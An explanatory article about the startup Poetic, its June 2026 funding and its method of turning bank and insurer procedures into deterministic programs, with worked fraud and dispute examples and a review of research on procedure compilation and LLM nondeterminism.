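# Poetic, the OpenAI-backed startup that turns financial procedures into software

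## The June 2026 announcement and the work Poetic automates

Poetic sells software to banks and insurers for work that their investigators, clerks and underwriters now do largely by hand, such as deciding whether to unlock an account after a fraud alert. Its system takes a customer's written procedures, adds corrections from experienced staff, and uses AI to turn the result into a conventional computer program that handles the cases. The company stayed out of public view until 10 June 2026, when it announced its funding and named some of its customers.

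Poetic raised $50 million in a Series A (the round that normally follows a start-up's seed funding) at a valuation of $500 million, according to its press release (Poetic, 2026). The venture firm Kleiner Perkins led the round, and Founders Fund, First Harmonic and OpenAI also took part. The company was previously called Forge.

Zaveri (2026), in *OpenAI Backs AI Startup Fielding Compliance, Underwriting Tasks*, reported for Bloomberg that Kleiner Perkins led the financing, but OpenAI is the only investor in the headline. The headline of The Next Web's *Poetic emerges from stealth with $50M from OpenAI to automate insurance underwriting* is wrong, since the $50 million came from the whole group of investors. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually puts in the largest sum, and the others join on those terms. Poetic gave no breakdown by investor, so the size of OpenAI's share is unknown.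 Markie Wagner, the founder and chief executive, listed the round's investors in two interviews that week, on the technology talk show TBPN and the video network theCUBE. Both times she named Kleiner Perkins, First Harmonic and a smaller firm, Genius Ventures, but not OpenAI. That omission would be odd if OpenAI were a main backer, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's stake is small.

*Poetic IPO*, a page on Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies (no relation to Poetic's old name), lists a slightly different amount, $45.24 million raised in a "Series A-1" at $26.70 a share. The label probably means the company issued the rest of the $50 million as another class of share. Forge Global also treats the $500 million valuation as including the new money, which would mean the investors bought about a tenth of the company.

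Poetic named two customers in the release: SoFi, an American online bank, and the insurer AIG. A third, Chime, which offers bank accounts through an app, appears on Poetic's website. Wagner names the same three in her June 2026 essay *Return on Tokens (ROT)*. She has also mentioned telecoms companies and other large banks without naming them. Poetic plans to use the new money to expand into more industries and add forward-deployed engineers, who work on site with a customer to build and fit the system.

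### The founder

Wagner began as a researcher. She was at Stanford and worked on machine learning at Google and its sister company Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. By her account on TBPN, she decided one Friday that the things she had built didn't matter much, and dropped out of Stanford the following Monday. She took a Thiel Fellowship, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation for young people who leave university. She told theCUBE that she then planned to work inside very old industries and had no company in mind.

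Wagner did this work through a consultancy, Delphi Labs. *Choose Good Quests*, which she wrote with Trae Stephens, describes it in an author's note as a research and advisory firm focused on applied AI. Stephens is a partner at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm. The consulting took Wagner to places like North Carolina, where she sat with people who had done the same back-office job for decades. She became convinced that they mostly followed written procedures, and that the AI of the time could not do the job. So she waited, and asked researchers she knew to tell her when the models were good enough.

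Poetic was founded in 2023, according to Forge Global and the insurance trade publication Coverager's *Poetic raises $50 million*. Founders Fund led the seed round. Leigh Marie Braswell, the Kleiner Perkins partner behind the Series A, had known Wagner since the Waymo years. She writes in Kleiner Perkins' *Poetic* (2026) that she backed the company at the seed stage, while Wagner was still finishing her last consulting job. Most of the people who valued the company at $500 million therefore already had a stake in it. Several news stories quoted Braswell's praise for the product, which should be read with that stake in mind.

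### Four cases from arrival to decision

Poetic and its customers name the kinds of work the system does, but they have not published a case from start to finish. The four cases below follow common practice at American firms, though the details vary a good deal between firms.

A bank customer gets a new phone, logs in from a hotel and sends $2,000 to someone she has never paid before. All of this is innocent, but a thief would do the same things. The bank's monitoring software gives the payment a high risk score, locks the account and places an alert in a queue. A fraud analyst later opens the alert in one system, the account history in a second and the login and device records in a third. He may also consult an outside identity-checking service. He follows instructions on what to check, such as whether the phone number or email address on the account changed shortly before the payment and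 whether the receiving account has turned up in other frauds. He may call the customer. Then he either unlocks the account or keeps it locked and has her prove who she is.

If the bank wrongly keeps an account locked, the customer may be unable to pay her rent. If it wrongly lifts the lock, a thief can empty the account, and the bank usually has to refund transfers the customer did not authorise. Delay also does harm, even when the decision is right. SoFi's chief executive, Anthony Noto, says that members used to wait days for access that the automated process now restores immediately. The volumes are also large. SoFi (2026) reported 15.8 million members in the middle of the year. If one member in a thousand had an account locked in a given month, a rate invented to illustrate the scale, the bank would have about 15,800 investigations to complete.

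A cardholder disputes a $180 charge because he doesn't recognise the shop or because the goods never came. Pega's *Turn every dispute into a moment of trust*, a page from a company that sells software for this work, groups fraud, scams, errors, non-delivery and billing disagreements together, and attributes roughly two-thirds of the volume to fraud. A disputes specialist first has to work out which of these it is, because the rest of the procedure depends on the answer. She opens the transaction record, looks for earlier purchases from the same merchant, and often gives the cardholder a provisional credit. If the claim looks sound, she files a chargeback, a demand through the card network (Visa, say) that the merchant's bank return the money. The merchant can respond with a receipt or proof of delivery, which she then has to evaluate.

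The card networks set a deadline for each step and list the evidence required for each type of claim. A specialist who picks the wrong type or files late can lose a valid claim, and the bank then absorbs the loss or leaves it with the customer. The bank also can't approve every claim, because some cardholders dispute purchases they did make. Poetic's website connects this dispute work with Chime.

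Banks have to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what risk they pose. They also have to do anti-money-laundering (AML) work, which includes monitoring transactions, investigating alerts and reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. For example, when a dry-cleaning business opens an account, an analyst checks its registration, identifies its real owners, searches sanctions lists and the news for those names, and gives the business a risk rating. A year later, the business is depositing about $9,000 in cash several times a week, just under the $10,000 above which American banks must report a cash deposit, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert.

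An investigator now pulls months of transactions, checks the KYC file for the turnover the owner said to expect, and repeats the searches. The shop may just be busy. The investigator either closes the alert and writes down why, or files a suspicious activity report, which includes a written account of the pattern. The bank can face a heavy fine if it misses a launderer. An honest owner under suspicion may lose the account and never learn why, because the law forbids the bank to tell a customer about such a report. The paperwork matters more here than in the other cases because an examiner may later check that the investigator took every required step, even on alerts closed without a report. Poetic claims KYC work at an unnamed "top bank", and Noto mentions compliance investigations at SoFi.

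A broker emails an insurer to request a quote for a client who owns forty warehouses. The broker attaches an application form, a spreadsheet of addresses and building values in the broker's own layout, and scanned records of several years of claims. An underwriting assistant types the data into the insurer's systems, checks whether the insurer wants this kind of risk, looks up any earlier policy, and writes back to ask for any missing information. An underwriter then runs the pricing tools, sets the conditions, and makes an offer or declines.

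A mistake in this work can take years to surface. If someone enters a wooden building as concrete, the insurer charges too little and may not find out until after a fire. Omitting a line from the spreadsheet can leave a client's warehouse uninsured. A slow answer can also lose the business to a faster rival. It is less certain than the coverage suggests that Poetic does this work at AIG. The Next Web describes the work there as processing brokers' quotes. Insurtech Insights' *$50m OpenAI-backed Poetic emerges from stealth to automate insurance underwriting and compliance* calls it underwriting-related and adds that the companies did not disclose the specific use. Poetic's own release describes it only as "a complex, multi-hour process".

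### Why people still do it

In all four cases somebody gathers evidence from several systems and works through an operating procedure, the company's written instructions for handling one kind of case. Wagner put the length of these documents at 100 pages on TBPN and at 200 on theCUBE. They are also incomplete, because experienced staff follow many unwritten rules. In one of her examples, the manual gives a threshold of $10,000, but everybody on the floor knows it is $1 million. She puts the number of such rules at about 3,000 in her essay and at "tens of thousands" on theCUBE, so it is best read as "a great many".

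This seems like ideal work for ordinary software. Conventional code is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output by the same steps. Wagner's example is a spreadsheet, where the same numbers and formulas produce the same result on any machine on any day. Such a program will not skip step 43 of a procedure, as a tired person might.

Software already does a lot of this work, more than Wagner allows when she says that code hasn't really been able to touch these procedures. In the cases above, software raised the alerts, locked the account and helped price the warehouses. People did the work in between, partly because ordinary code compares numbers in fixed fields very well but can do little with a merchant's letter or a spreadsheet in an unfamiliar layout. Programmers also can't write down a rule that nobody has told them. Wagner adds that, until AI could write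 code, there were too few engineers to program everything a business does and keep changing the programs as the business changed.

Robotic process automation (RPA) was an attempt to get round part of this. Many older systems in banks and insurers give other programs no convenient way to connect, so an RPA script uses the screen as a clerk would. It opens the window, copies a figure from one field, pastes it into another and clicks "save". This can work well for a high-volume task that never changes, but the script depends on the screen staying the same. On TBPN, Wagner gave the examples of a button moving, a column's name changing from one month to the next, and a business wanting yearly transactions instead of monthly ones. After any of these changes, the script may stop or, worse, carry on with the wrong column.

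Wagner sells a competing product, so she is not a neutral source on RPA. But John Furrier, who interviewed her for theCUBE and has followed the RPA company UiPath for years, also describes the older approach as based on static rules, and says UiPath itself is now moving away from it. (Poetic has hired from UiPath, among other places.) Wagner also criticizes drag-and-drop tools, which staff use to assemble an automation from ready-made blocks. She says they are quick for simple jobs but can't express a process that takes five hours to run.

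Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, made it possible for a machine to read both the letter and the odd spreadsheet. Suppliers bill for these models by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one, so the bill grows with everything a model reads and writes. A 200-page procedure at 500 words a page comes to at least 100,000 tokens, and a model that had to read all of it for every alert would use that many before reading the customer's file.

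The usual way to put a language model to work on a long task is as an agent: the model gets a goal and some tools, such as access to a browser or a database, and chooses its next step as it works. Wagner compares this to someone who makes a sandwich by standing at the refrigerator and debating each ingredient, every time. An agent has a real advantage over an RPA script, since it can look for the button that moved. But a worker that decides afresh on each case may also decide differently, or leave out a step. On TBPN Wagner cites an unnamed chief executive for whom 80% on a test is a great score and useless in underwriting. (This was a remark in conversation, and she did not say which agents or which test he had in mind.)

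Poetic splits the job into two stages. In the build stage, AI writes or rewrites the program. In the run stage, the program handles the cases with little or no AI. Wagner compares this to a cook who works out a recipe once and then follows it. This still leaves the problem she met as a consultant, which is that much of the procedure was never written down.

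## Turning procedures and unwritten rules into a program

Poetic begins with a single procedure. Wagner told theCUBE that her team works with a leader at the customer to find the one that would matter most to the business if it became software. The customer then collects the documents that define the job. Poetic's website lists operating procedures, training videos and historical examples. The historical examples are probably the best of these for finding unwritten rules, because they record what staff did rather than what they were told to do.

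The system uses this material to draft an AI operating procedure, a step-by-step document in English, and turns it into code. The code then runs on some cases. Experts review the results and point out missing rules or wrong thresholds, and the document and code are updated to match. Wagner says that after enough rounds, all the rules exist as English but run as code. The English version matters because most of these experts are not programmers. After launch, it also serves as the customer's authoritative description of the process.

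### A card dispute, from manual to program

Poetic has not published one of these documents, so the following example is fictional. Suppose a bank's manual has four sentences on what to do when a cardholder doesn't recognise a charge:

> Find the charge. If it is small, refund it and close the case. If the cardholder has used the merchant before, decline the claim. Otherwise, treat the charge as fraud.

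To turn this into rules, the system needs a number for "small" and a list of steps for "treat as fraud". It gets the number from past cases, in which staff refunded almost every charge up to $25 without checking anything else. It gets the steps from a training video. The first draft has three rules:

1. If the charge is $25 or less, refund it and close the case.
2. If the cardholder has used the merchant before, decline the claim.
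3. Otherwise, block the card, give a provisional credit and file a chargeback for fraud.

The bank runs this draft on a few hundred old disputes. An experienced specialist reviews the results and finds two that are wrong.

One is from a woman who disputes a $60 charge from her gym. She had paid the gym every month for a year, so her claim fails under rule 2. But she explains in her letter that she cancelled in March and the gym charged her again in April. The specialist says the bank should give her a provisional credit and file the chargeback as a cancelled subscription, which the card networks treat as a separate type of claim.

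The other is from a man disputing four $20 charges, all made in the same week at an online shop he has never used. Rule 1 refunds all four and closes the cases, so whoever stole the card number can keep using it. The specialist says thieves often test a stolen card with small purchases, so she always adds up the charges before deciding whether the amount is small. Everyone on her team does this, but none of them thought to put it in the manual.

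After her corrections, the program looks like this:

```
cancel_date = date of cancellation given in the letter, if any   # language model
total = sum of this cardholder's disputed charges
        from this merchant in the last 7 days

if cancel_date exists and charge_date is after cancel_date:
    give provisional credit
    file chargeback as "cancelled subscription"
else if total <= $25:
    refund and close
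else if cardholder has earlier, undisputed purchases from this merchant:
    decline claim
else:
    block card
    give provisional credit
    file chargeback as "fraud"
```

Only the first line needs a language model, to read the letter. Ordinary code can do the rest. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample program that divides the work the same way to decide whether an insurer should pay for a diabetes and weight-loss drug. A language model extracts the diagnosis and a few measurements from the patient's chart, and fixed rules approve or deny the claim. If the model returns an implausible blood-sugar reading, the program sends the case to a person.

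### Why experts can't simply write their rules down

When reviewing a batch, the specialist can find a missing rule only if one of the cases needs it, so Poetic also sends engineers to watch people work. In her essay, Wagner describes them sitting beside staff in places like Nebraska and Providence, asking "What did you just do?" and "Why did you do that?" hundreds of times. Most of her team are engineers, many from the data company Palantir, and they spend weeks at a time with a customer.

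So people do much of the learning that the website credits to AI, and they may do much of the programming too. Forge's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement under the company's old name, asks for someone to break ambiguous workflows into precise steps and then "write code and build production-grade processes".

Poetic's loop is very close to the way researchers and companies built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs applied a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, ran them on cases and went back to ask what had gone wrong. MYCIN, at Stanford, recommended treatments for serious infections. XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which parts a customer's order needed.

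This step was very slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the field, saw it as the main obstacle to building such systems, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Part of the trouble is that experts stop noticing the rules they use. If you ask the disputes specialist how she handles small charges, she will probably recite the manual, but when she sees four charges of $20, she knows at once what to do and can then usually say why. The rules also kept changing. XCON grew to several thousand rules, and its maintainers had to rewrite a large share of them every year.

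Language models remove some of this labour. A model can read a long manual and draft the rules in minutes, then write and revise the code. It may also infer an unwritten rule from past cases, for instance if staff repeatedly blocked cards after several small charges. But if nobody recorded the reason for a decision, someone still has to ask. Kleiner Perkins agrees with Wagner that the hard part is translating human expertise, not the model itself. The weeks on site suggest that questioning staff is still a bottleneck, even though writing the rules and code has become less of one.

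### Poetic's programming language

In its press release, Poetic says it built a programming language in which operators define complex workflows in natural language. Another job advertisement, Forge's *Platform Engineer*, gives the fullest description of this "English programming language", which combines structured control flow (the ifs and loops of ordinary code) with instructions in plain English. The company also built the editor in which people write it, the compiler that translates it and the software that runs it. ZipRecruiter's *16 Poetic Jobs Hiring Near You* still included the same description in August 2026, after the company had changed its name.

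Some steps in Poetic's programs probably call a language model, like the line that reads the letter in the dispute example. If some instructions are still in English when a case arrives, a model has to carry them out. The *Platform Engineer* advertisement also lists running multi-hour processes "with human-level judgment" among the problems its engineers think about, and Wagner spoke to theCUBE of "almost no tokens", not none. The company hasn't said how many steps call a model.

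*RunAgent* (2026), for example, presents a language of this kind in which the author writes each step in English and adds a few reserved keywords. One keyword makes the system run a step as Python code, another sends the step to a language model, and a third repeats a step for every item in a list. If a step has no keyword, the system chooses between code and the model. Poetic's language may or may not resemble this one, since the company has released neither its syntax nor a sample program.

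Poetic also has not named the models that write its code, and OpenAI's investment does not establish that they are OpenAI's. The company has not explained how it checks that the code matches the English instructions, who has to approve a change, or how many rounds of correction a typical procedure needs. The Next Web noted that Poetic had disclosed little about how the system works. It is unclear whether a customer could take its procedures to another supplier. *FLOW-BENCH* (2025) describes a method that turns English into Python and then into BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, but Poetic has announced nothing comparable.

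### What published studies have found

Several research groups have built systems that turn written procedures into programs, and they describe their methods in much more detail than Poetic does. Their results show what this approach can do and where it tends to fail, but none of the groups tested Poetic itself.

*Structuring the Unstructured* (Giroh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes SYNTACT, a system that turns vague procedures at Amazon into workflows. SYNTACT first generates questions about what the procedure leaves out. It searches internal documents for answers, and if it finds none, it makes an assumption or asks a person. Then it plans the steps and writes the workflow. The full system reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 80.1% without the questions. Simpler setups, in which a single model drafted the workflow and revised its own work, scored between 6.5% and 20.8%. That gap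 would probably be smaller today, because the study used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025.

Asking questions helped more when the procedure was worse. When the researchers damaged a quarter of the steps in a good procedure, by removing them or making them vague, the full system scored 76%, compared with 62% for the version that didn't ask questions. This is encouraging for Poetic's practice of asking people, but the researchers compared the end-to-end results with only four hand-checked reference workflows.

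Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, ran a larger test, with 488 cases from 11 kinds of work that included customer service, medical referrals and checks on business customers. Their compiler, ARTIC, splits a procedure into steps, states which information each step may use, and puts the branching between steps into code. They compared four ways of handling the cases, each with three different language models:

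| How the procedure reached the model | Cases resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| As plain text | 46–62% |
| As a clearer rewrite of the text | 46–76% |
| As code written directly by a coding agent | 72–73% |
| As a workflow compiled by ARTIC | 82–85% |

ARTIC still uses a language model inside each step, so it falls between an agent and what Poetic describes. Its method for checking the translation is the most useful part for judging Poetic. ARTIC makes up test cases, has a model work through each one twice, first following the original text and then the compiled version, and looks for differences. In one procedure, the original accepted referrals only from certain people, but the compiled version checked only that a referral existed. A test case with a referral from someone outside that group exposed the error. Without checks on the translation, the system did 16 percentage points worse.

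In the study, compiling a procedure cost under $3 on average and typically took under five minutes. If Poetic's costs are similar, nearly all the spending in its build stage goes to people. But the compiled procedures averaged about nine steps and the longest had 15, while Wagner talks about manuals of 100 or 200 pages. A long procedure has many more chances for one rule to interfere with another, and the study doesn't show how the error rate grows with length.

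Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, tested a design closer to Poetic's, in which a model writes the code once and ordinary software runs it. On 400 short tasks with clean inputs, 96% of the programs gave the right answer. The other 16 produced wrong values without an error message. The researchers caught them before deployment only because they had the right answers to compare with. A bank would have to get those answers from past cases or from experts, which is another reason the review stage matters.

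They also ran a test on 5,680 invoices, many badly scanned and all in different vendors' layouts. Fixed rules alone extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the compiled program called a language model to read each invoice, it extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as using the model directly. So a good deal of the work that begins with brokers' spreadsheets and customers' letters may stay outside the code, even if "everything that can become code does", as Wagner puts it.

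### Where the method can go wrong

The word "before" in the dispute example did no harm in the draft, but it causes an error once the four $20 charges get past the refund rule. A program that takes the manual literally will treat the first charge as an earlier purchase and decline the other three. No specialist would make this mistake, so whoever wrote the manual had no reason to rule it out. The revised version does so by adding the word "undisputed". Xu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model read "or" in a condition as "and" and sent a patient to the wrong programme.

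The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this kind of problem made programming in English foolish, because it is easy to write nonsense in ordinary language without noticing. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, replies in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that almost all programs already start as requirements in English. He says that programmers deal with the ambiguity by going back to ask what people meant, and that language models can now join that conversation. This is a good defence of Poetic's feedback loop, but it works less well where nobody can see that the answer is wrong. Brooker concedes that such cases need more precise tools.

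A rule written in code has only one meaning. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) illustrates this with a condition that compares a number with 0.9. But the translation into code can get the meaning wrong, and an expert who approves the English may never see the code. Brooker describes a method from colleagues at Amazon in which the customer reviews a restatement of the rules, along with test cases that the system generates. The AI operating procedure could serve as such a restatement, provided it matches the program. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that translates text into formal logic and verifies the result, but still warns against safety-critical use without review by an independent expert.

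A clearly written procedure can still leave out knowledge needed to follow it. *SOP-Bench* (2025), which supplied most of the procedures in Xu and colleagues' test, compares two real procedures. The seven-page one had little ambiguity but relied heavily on unwritten knowledge, while the three-page one was vaguer but relied less on it.

Experts also disagree. One specialist may add up a week of charges while her colleague adds up a month, and both can continue for years without anyone noticing. A program has to use one period for every case. According to Poetic's website, the system learns from the customer's "most talented operators", which reduces the number of opinions but doesn't show whose is right. In Wagner's essay, the choice belongs to a "process lead", the person responsible for the results. It's arguably better to have the disagreement in the open, but a bad choice in the program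 affects every case instead of just one specialist's.

The revised program can still be wrong in cases nobody has corrected yet. For example, it still declines any claim over $25 if the cardholder has earlier purchases from the merchant. That may be reasonable for a local shop, but nearly every cardholder has bought something from a huge online marketplace, so the rule would turn away most victims of a thief who shops there.

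The revision also introduced a fault. The draft immediately refunded a customer who cancelled a $9 streaming service and was charged again. The new program checks for a cancellation first, so it files a chargeback over the $9, which probably costs the bank more than the refund. Wagner says customers can test a change against all their past cases, which would reveal this fault if the history includes such a dispute. The test can't show how the program would handle a type of fraud that first appears next month. Past decisions also include mistakes, which a program that matches those decisions perfectly will repeat.

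Some steps cannot be written as rules. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) separates steps that a machine must execute exactly as specified, such as loops and branches, from steps with no single right output, such as summarising a text or making a judgement. Xu and colleagues encountered the second kind in their checks on business customers, where the procedure told staff to use their experience to decide whether a mismatched name or address was a typing error or a sign of an invented business. ARTIC resolved only 62–64% of those cases, better than the 44–48% from plain text but far below its average. In warehouse inspection, another task that needed judgement, one model resolved 80% of the cases from the plain text and only 50% from the compiled workflow.

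Know-your-customer checks, which Poetic says it automates, constantly raise this sort of question. A designer can replace the judgement with a crude rule, pass it to a language model or send the case to a person. The crude rule is the cheapest and most predictable option, but also the most likely to reject an honest business because of a small error, such as a misspelt street name.

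## Running the program and repairing it

By the time a case arrives, the program already contains every step. Take the woman from the dispute example, whose gym charged her $60 in April after she cancelled in March. The bank's system passes her dispute to the program, which works through its lines in order and records what happened at each one. The log might look like this:

```
dispute 48213, program version 12
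1  read letter            cancel_date = 14 March   (language model)
2  add up charges         total = $60
3  charge after cancel?   yes
4  provisional credit     $60 given
5  chargeback             filed as "cancelled subscription"
```

Poetic says on its website that audit logs capture every action and cannot be altered afterwards. The logs stay in the customer's system, and Poetic says it retains none of the data. With a record like the one above, a manager can see which rule decided the case, which is often hard to work out from a clerk's notes. Poetic has not published a sample log, so it is unclear whether its logs include the values each step read (the date, the $60) or only the actions that followed.

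### AI as the compiler, code as the runtime

Wagner sums up this design in a heading of her essay, "AI is a Compiler, Not a Runtime". A compiler translates a program once, before anyone uses it, from a language people write into instructions a machine can carry out. She uses "runtime" to mean whatever carries out those instructions each time the program runs. She thinks companies make a mistake by using agents for both jobs when they need AI only for the first. She makes an exception for chat, where nobody knows what the customer will say next.

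Wagner admits that computer science has a more precise definition of a compiler. An ordinary compiler follows fixed rules, so an engineer can throw away the compiled program and get an equivalent one by running the compiler again. With a language model, that isn't guaranteed. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's successful runs on everyday tasks, such as moving an alarm, and had AI turn the recordings into programs. When they had AI convert the same recordings three times, the programs for one task had 20, 15 and 19 steps.

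All of those versions passed the researchers' ten test cases, but a bank can't rely on that with a 200-page procedure. It has to keep the exact code it tested, because the English document alone won't reliably produce the same program again.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Poetic promises "deterministic, near-tokenless execution" in its press release. Its design guarantees determinism only for the path through the rules, not for the output of any language model that the program calls or for the result after outside data has changed.

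If the cancellation date is 14 March and the charge date is 2 April, the code will file the chargeback every time. Ordinary software provides this consistency with almost no extra effort. Trooskens and colleagues found that their compiled programs gave identical results on every repeat, compared with 95% when a language model handled each request directly. But those programs made no model calls as they ran, and the researchers treat variation in such calls separately.

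Suppose the woman's letter says only "I told them in March that I was done." A model might classify this as a cancellation on one run and as a general complaint on the next. The code would then correctly apply the rules for whichever classification it received. Two customers with identical letters could therefore get different decisions, even though the rules involve no chance.

Outside data can also change the result. Suppose the man with the four $20 charges reports only one of them on Monday. The total is $20, so the program refunds it and closes the case. By Thursday he has reported all four, the total is $80, and the program blocks his card. The results should differ, but the bank must be able to explain on Thursday why the program did what it did on Monday, so the log must contain the $20 total. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, recommend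 recording or freezing outside data for this reason. Otherwise, if the database has changed, a second run will use different data from the first.

### Why a model can answer the same prompt differently

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt should get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

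Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the huge number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

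A company that hosts a model processes many customers' prompts together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which can slightly change the results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on different text. The answer to a bank's prompt can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

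The lab sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. After the lab made the chips add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for hosting models. One test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in ordinary use, but every test produced only one distinct output in the new deterministic mode.

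Other hosting software has begun to adopt the fix, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). The fix slows the model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one job went from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, another study from 2025, reports that the type and number of chips can also change the answers. So a bank can get repeatable answers if it hosts its own model and controls the hardware and software. If it rents a model, it depends on the supplier, who may also replace the model with a newer version.

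For a clearly written letter, rounding will rarely matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences barely affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but have a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Unstable answers are therefore likely to come from ambiguous letters, where a specialist might also hesitate. Making the model repeatable would not help much with these letters, since it could misread them the same way every time.

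### Why reading a document may still need a model

Poetic could avoid this problem by using no models in the run stage, but free-form documents make that difficult. Code can easily find a date that follows the words "cancelled on", but it has no good way to handle "I quit the week after Easter". In the invoice test by Trooskens and colleagues, the fixed rules found only about 10% of customer names and 9% of currency amounts.

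The programs that García-Carrasco and colleagues built show which tasks tend to need a model and which can be done by code alone. One program removed songs from playlists according to their year of release. It needed no model, since code could pick the year and the word "before" or "after" out of the request. Another had to match a request to one of the music genres in a database, so it called a model once per run. The model had to choose from a list of those genres, and the program treated any other answer as an error.

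A bank could do the same with the gym letter. The model would choose among "cancelled before the charge", "cancelled after the charge", "did not cancel" and "unclear", and the program would send the unclear letters to a person. This rules out nonsense answers, though the model can still choose the wrong option.

One can only infer where Poetic's own programs call a model. The website promises zero data retention, "including for AI", which suggests that a model processes customers' data at some point, but that could be during the build stage. The programs seem most likely to call a model when handling letters from cardholders and attachments from brokers.

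### How a repair would work

Something the program depends on will eventually change. Poetic says that AI maintains the automations, "self-healing as enterprise applications and data evolve". Wagner describes a loop in which the software learns when the world changes, regenerates its code, tests itself against the objective, and runs the new code until the next change. Neither account explains how this works, but any such repair has to start with a person or a system detecting the change.

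A missing button is easy to detect. If the bank's software supplier renames the "Issue credit" button "Adjust balance", the program can't find the old button and stops. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a system called PreAct, whose programs check that each screen is the expected one and hand over to an agent if it isn't. Poetic hasn't said whether its cases go to an agent, a person or a queue during a repair.

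A change to a data field may cause an error or may pass unnoticed. When a rule changes, for example if the bank raises its limit for small refunds to $50 or Visa shortens a deadline, the old program will run without errors but give wrong results until somebody updates it. "Self-healing" can therefore apply to changes in screens and some data, but a person has to report a new rule.

Next, AI rewrites the code. It would probably work from the AI operating procedure, the old code, the error message and the new screen. In the system that Trooskens and colleagues built, a program that fails a test goes back to the model together with the errors. It is safer to rewrite only the broken step, because a fresh translation of the whole procedure may also change parts that worked. (Repairs use tokens, so frequent changes raise the running cost.)

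The new version must then pass tests. Trooskens and colleagues use four: a security scan, a check that the code is well formed, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison with known correct answers. The 16 programs that gave wrong values in their study passed the well-formedness check and the trial run, and only the comparison revealed the errors.

When a repair only deals with a renamed button, the bank can simply require the repaired program to make the same decision as the old one on every past case. But a new rule should change some decisions, and someone has to judge whether the right ones changed. That judgment depends on Wagner's "objective", and a badly chosen one could do real damage. For example, if the bank looked only at how much it paid out, a program that declined every dispute would get the best score.

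Finally, the bank puts the new version into service. A cautious bank would first run it in shadow, where it works through live cases and records what it would have done without making the actual decisions. When the change is a new rule, the old program can keep making those decisions during the trial. But if the old program has stopped working, staff would have to handle the cases, and there would be strong pressure to skip the trial. Disputes can also stay open for weeks, so the bank has to decide whether a case that began under version 12 should finish under version 12 or version 13.

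### Who approves the change

In Wagner's essay, the process lead chooses between versions of a process, but Wagner leaves open how repairs are approved. A bank could reasonably accept a repair for a renamed button automatically, provided decisions on past cases stay the same, and require the process lead to approve any change to a rule. But it isn't always obvious whether a repair changes a rule.

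Suppose the bank takes disputes through an online form with one box for the date of cancellation. A redesign replaces it with two boxes, "date you asked to cancel" and "date your membership ended", but the program needs one date. The woman asked to cancel in March. If her contract ran until the end of April, the April charge is wrong by the first date but legitimate by the second. If AI picks one of the boxes, it makes a policy decision for the bank, perhaps without anyone noticing, because to an engineer the change looks like a renamed field.

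Whoever approves the repair therefore needs to see the altered sentence in the AI operating procedure and a few cases that the choice would affect, not just a message that all tests passed. This takes time, which partly defeats the purpose of automatic repair, but it seems worthwhile for a program that decides thousands of cases.

### Replaying past cases

After the program has run for some months, the bank has a step-by-step record of every case and can run a new rule on those cases to see what changes. Wagner gives the example "What if we approved every dispute under $25?" and says a customer could know the answer in minutes.

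Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank investigates every claim, however small. Last year it had 10,000 disputes under $25, averaging $15, and it approved 7,000 and declined 3,000. The replay shows that the new rule would also have approved the 3,000 it declined, at a cost of $45,000. If each investigation cost $8, the bank would have saved $80,000 by skipping them all. The rule therefore appears to gain $35,000 a year, leaving aside what the bank recovers from merchants.

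This is useful and much faster than asking a committee to estimate the effect, but it requires a good log. If a language model rereads every letter during the replay, some of its answers will differ from last year's for reasons unrelated to the new rule. If 1% of the readings change across 100,000 letters, that alone could change 1,000 cases. So the replay should use the logged readings and call a model only where the new rule needs information that isn't in the log.

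Some questions also require data that the old program never collected. Wagner told theCUBE that a customer could ask what would happen if the review period were twice as long. If the program looked at seven days of charges, its log contains only those seven days. To test fourteen, the bank has to retrieve the other seven from its records, as they stood on the day of the decision.

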